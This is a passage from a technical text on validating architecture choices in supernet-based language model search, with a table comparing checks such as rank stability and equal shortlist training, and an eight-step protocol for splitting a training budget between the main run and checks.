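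High stability is harder to interpret, because every checkpoint can share the same error. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints made the rankings in that space more stable but no more accurate. Stability during targeted training is even weaker evidence, because the training helps keep the chosen candidates at the top of the ranking.

The table compares the checks, starting with those that take the least compute.

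| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test data | Luck in the winner's score | Unequal training and ill-fitting shared weights | Scoring only |
| Fixed random set of unselected candidates | Coupling between scores and training; sometimes a rival that wins despite less training | Whether the others would have won with equal training | Scoring only |
| Rank stability over checkpoints | Rankings that are still changing, if training is uniform | Errors that all the checkpoints share; later reversals | Scoring and storage |
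| Equal short training of a shortlist | A wrong order that shows up early | Late reversals; candidates not on the list | About 2% of the final training per candidate in Minitron |
| The winner's training for the runner-up | Whether the runner-up was a better choice | All other candidates | As much as the winner's targeted training |
| Parallel run with uniform training | A lead that depends on targeting | Bias from shared weights; candidates it rarely trains | A second run of the same length |
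| Random search with equal compute | Scores that give no useful guidance | A good choice that is not the best | As much as the search |
| Full stand-alone training | A wrong choice among the finalists | Candidates not trained; gaps smaller than the variation between runs | One full run per finalist, or more with repeats |

### A protocol for one main run and a few small ones

Suppose a team wants one language model at a particular running cost. It is training a supernet uniformly and can then afford 100 billion tokens of targeted training, plus 20 billion for checks. It could proceed as follows:

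1. **Set the rules in advance.** Choose the main score and the smallest difference that matters, and put aside test data for the last step.
2. **Measure stability.** Save five checkpoints during the uniform stage. At each one, score the same 200 candidates of the right cost on two separate halves of the validation data. Half of these candidates should be random and half should be early favourites of the search.
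3. **Decide when to commit.** Compare the top-ten overlap between checkpoints with the overlap between the two halves at a single checkpoint. If the checkpoints agree clearly less well, continue the uniform training. Otherwise, save the weights as a common starting point.
4. **Train a shortlist equally.** Take the leader, the next two candidates, the one that improved most between the last two checkpoints, and a random one from the top 20. Train each in its own copy of the model for 2 billion tokens, with the same data and learning rate. Train the leader a second time with the data in a different order. The leader's first run is the start of the main run, so the other five runs use 10 billion tokens of the budget for checks.
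5. **Choose the main candidate and a rival.** If another candidate beats the leader by more than the gap between the leader's own two runs, make it the main candidate. Two runs give only a rough idea of the noise, so treat a close result as a tie. When choosing the rival, consider its rate of improvement as well as its score, so that a slow starter like B stays in the comparison.
6. **Extend the comparison.** Train both the main candidate and the rival to 10 billion tokens. Then make a copy of each and lower its learning rate to zero over another 1 billion tokens, so that neither benefits from a better moment in its schedule. The rival's extra 8 billion tokens and the two copies use the rest of the budget for checks.
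7. **Commit.** If the rival's copy is better, give the remaining 90 billion tokens to the rival, which will then also have had 100 billion in total. If not, continue with the main candidate. A reversal after this point would go unnoticed.
8. **Test and report.** Score the final model once on the reserved data. Report its accuracy separately from the evidence for its configuration, for example that it was the best of five after 2 billion tokens each and beat its closest rival after 10 billion.

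A team that needs models at several speeds probably can't do all of this for each one. It could still carry out the first three steps at every speed, because scoring takes little compute, and run the training comparisons only at the speed most of its users will get.
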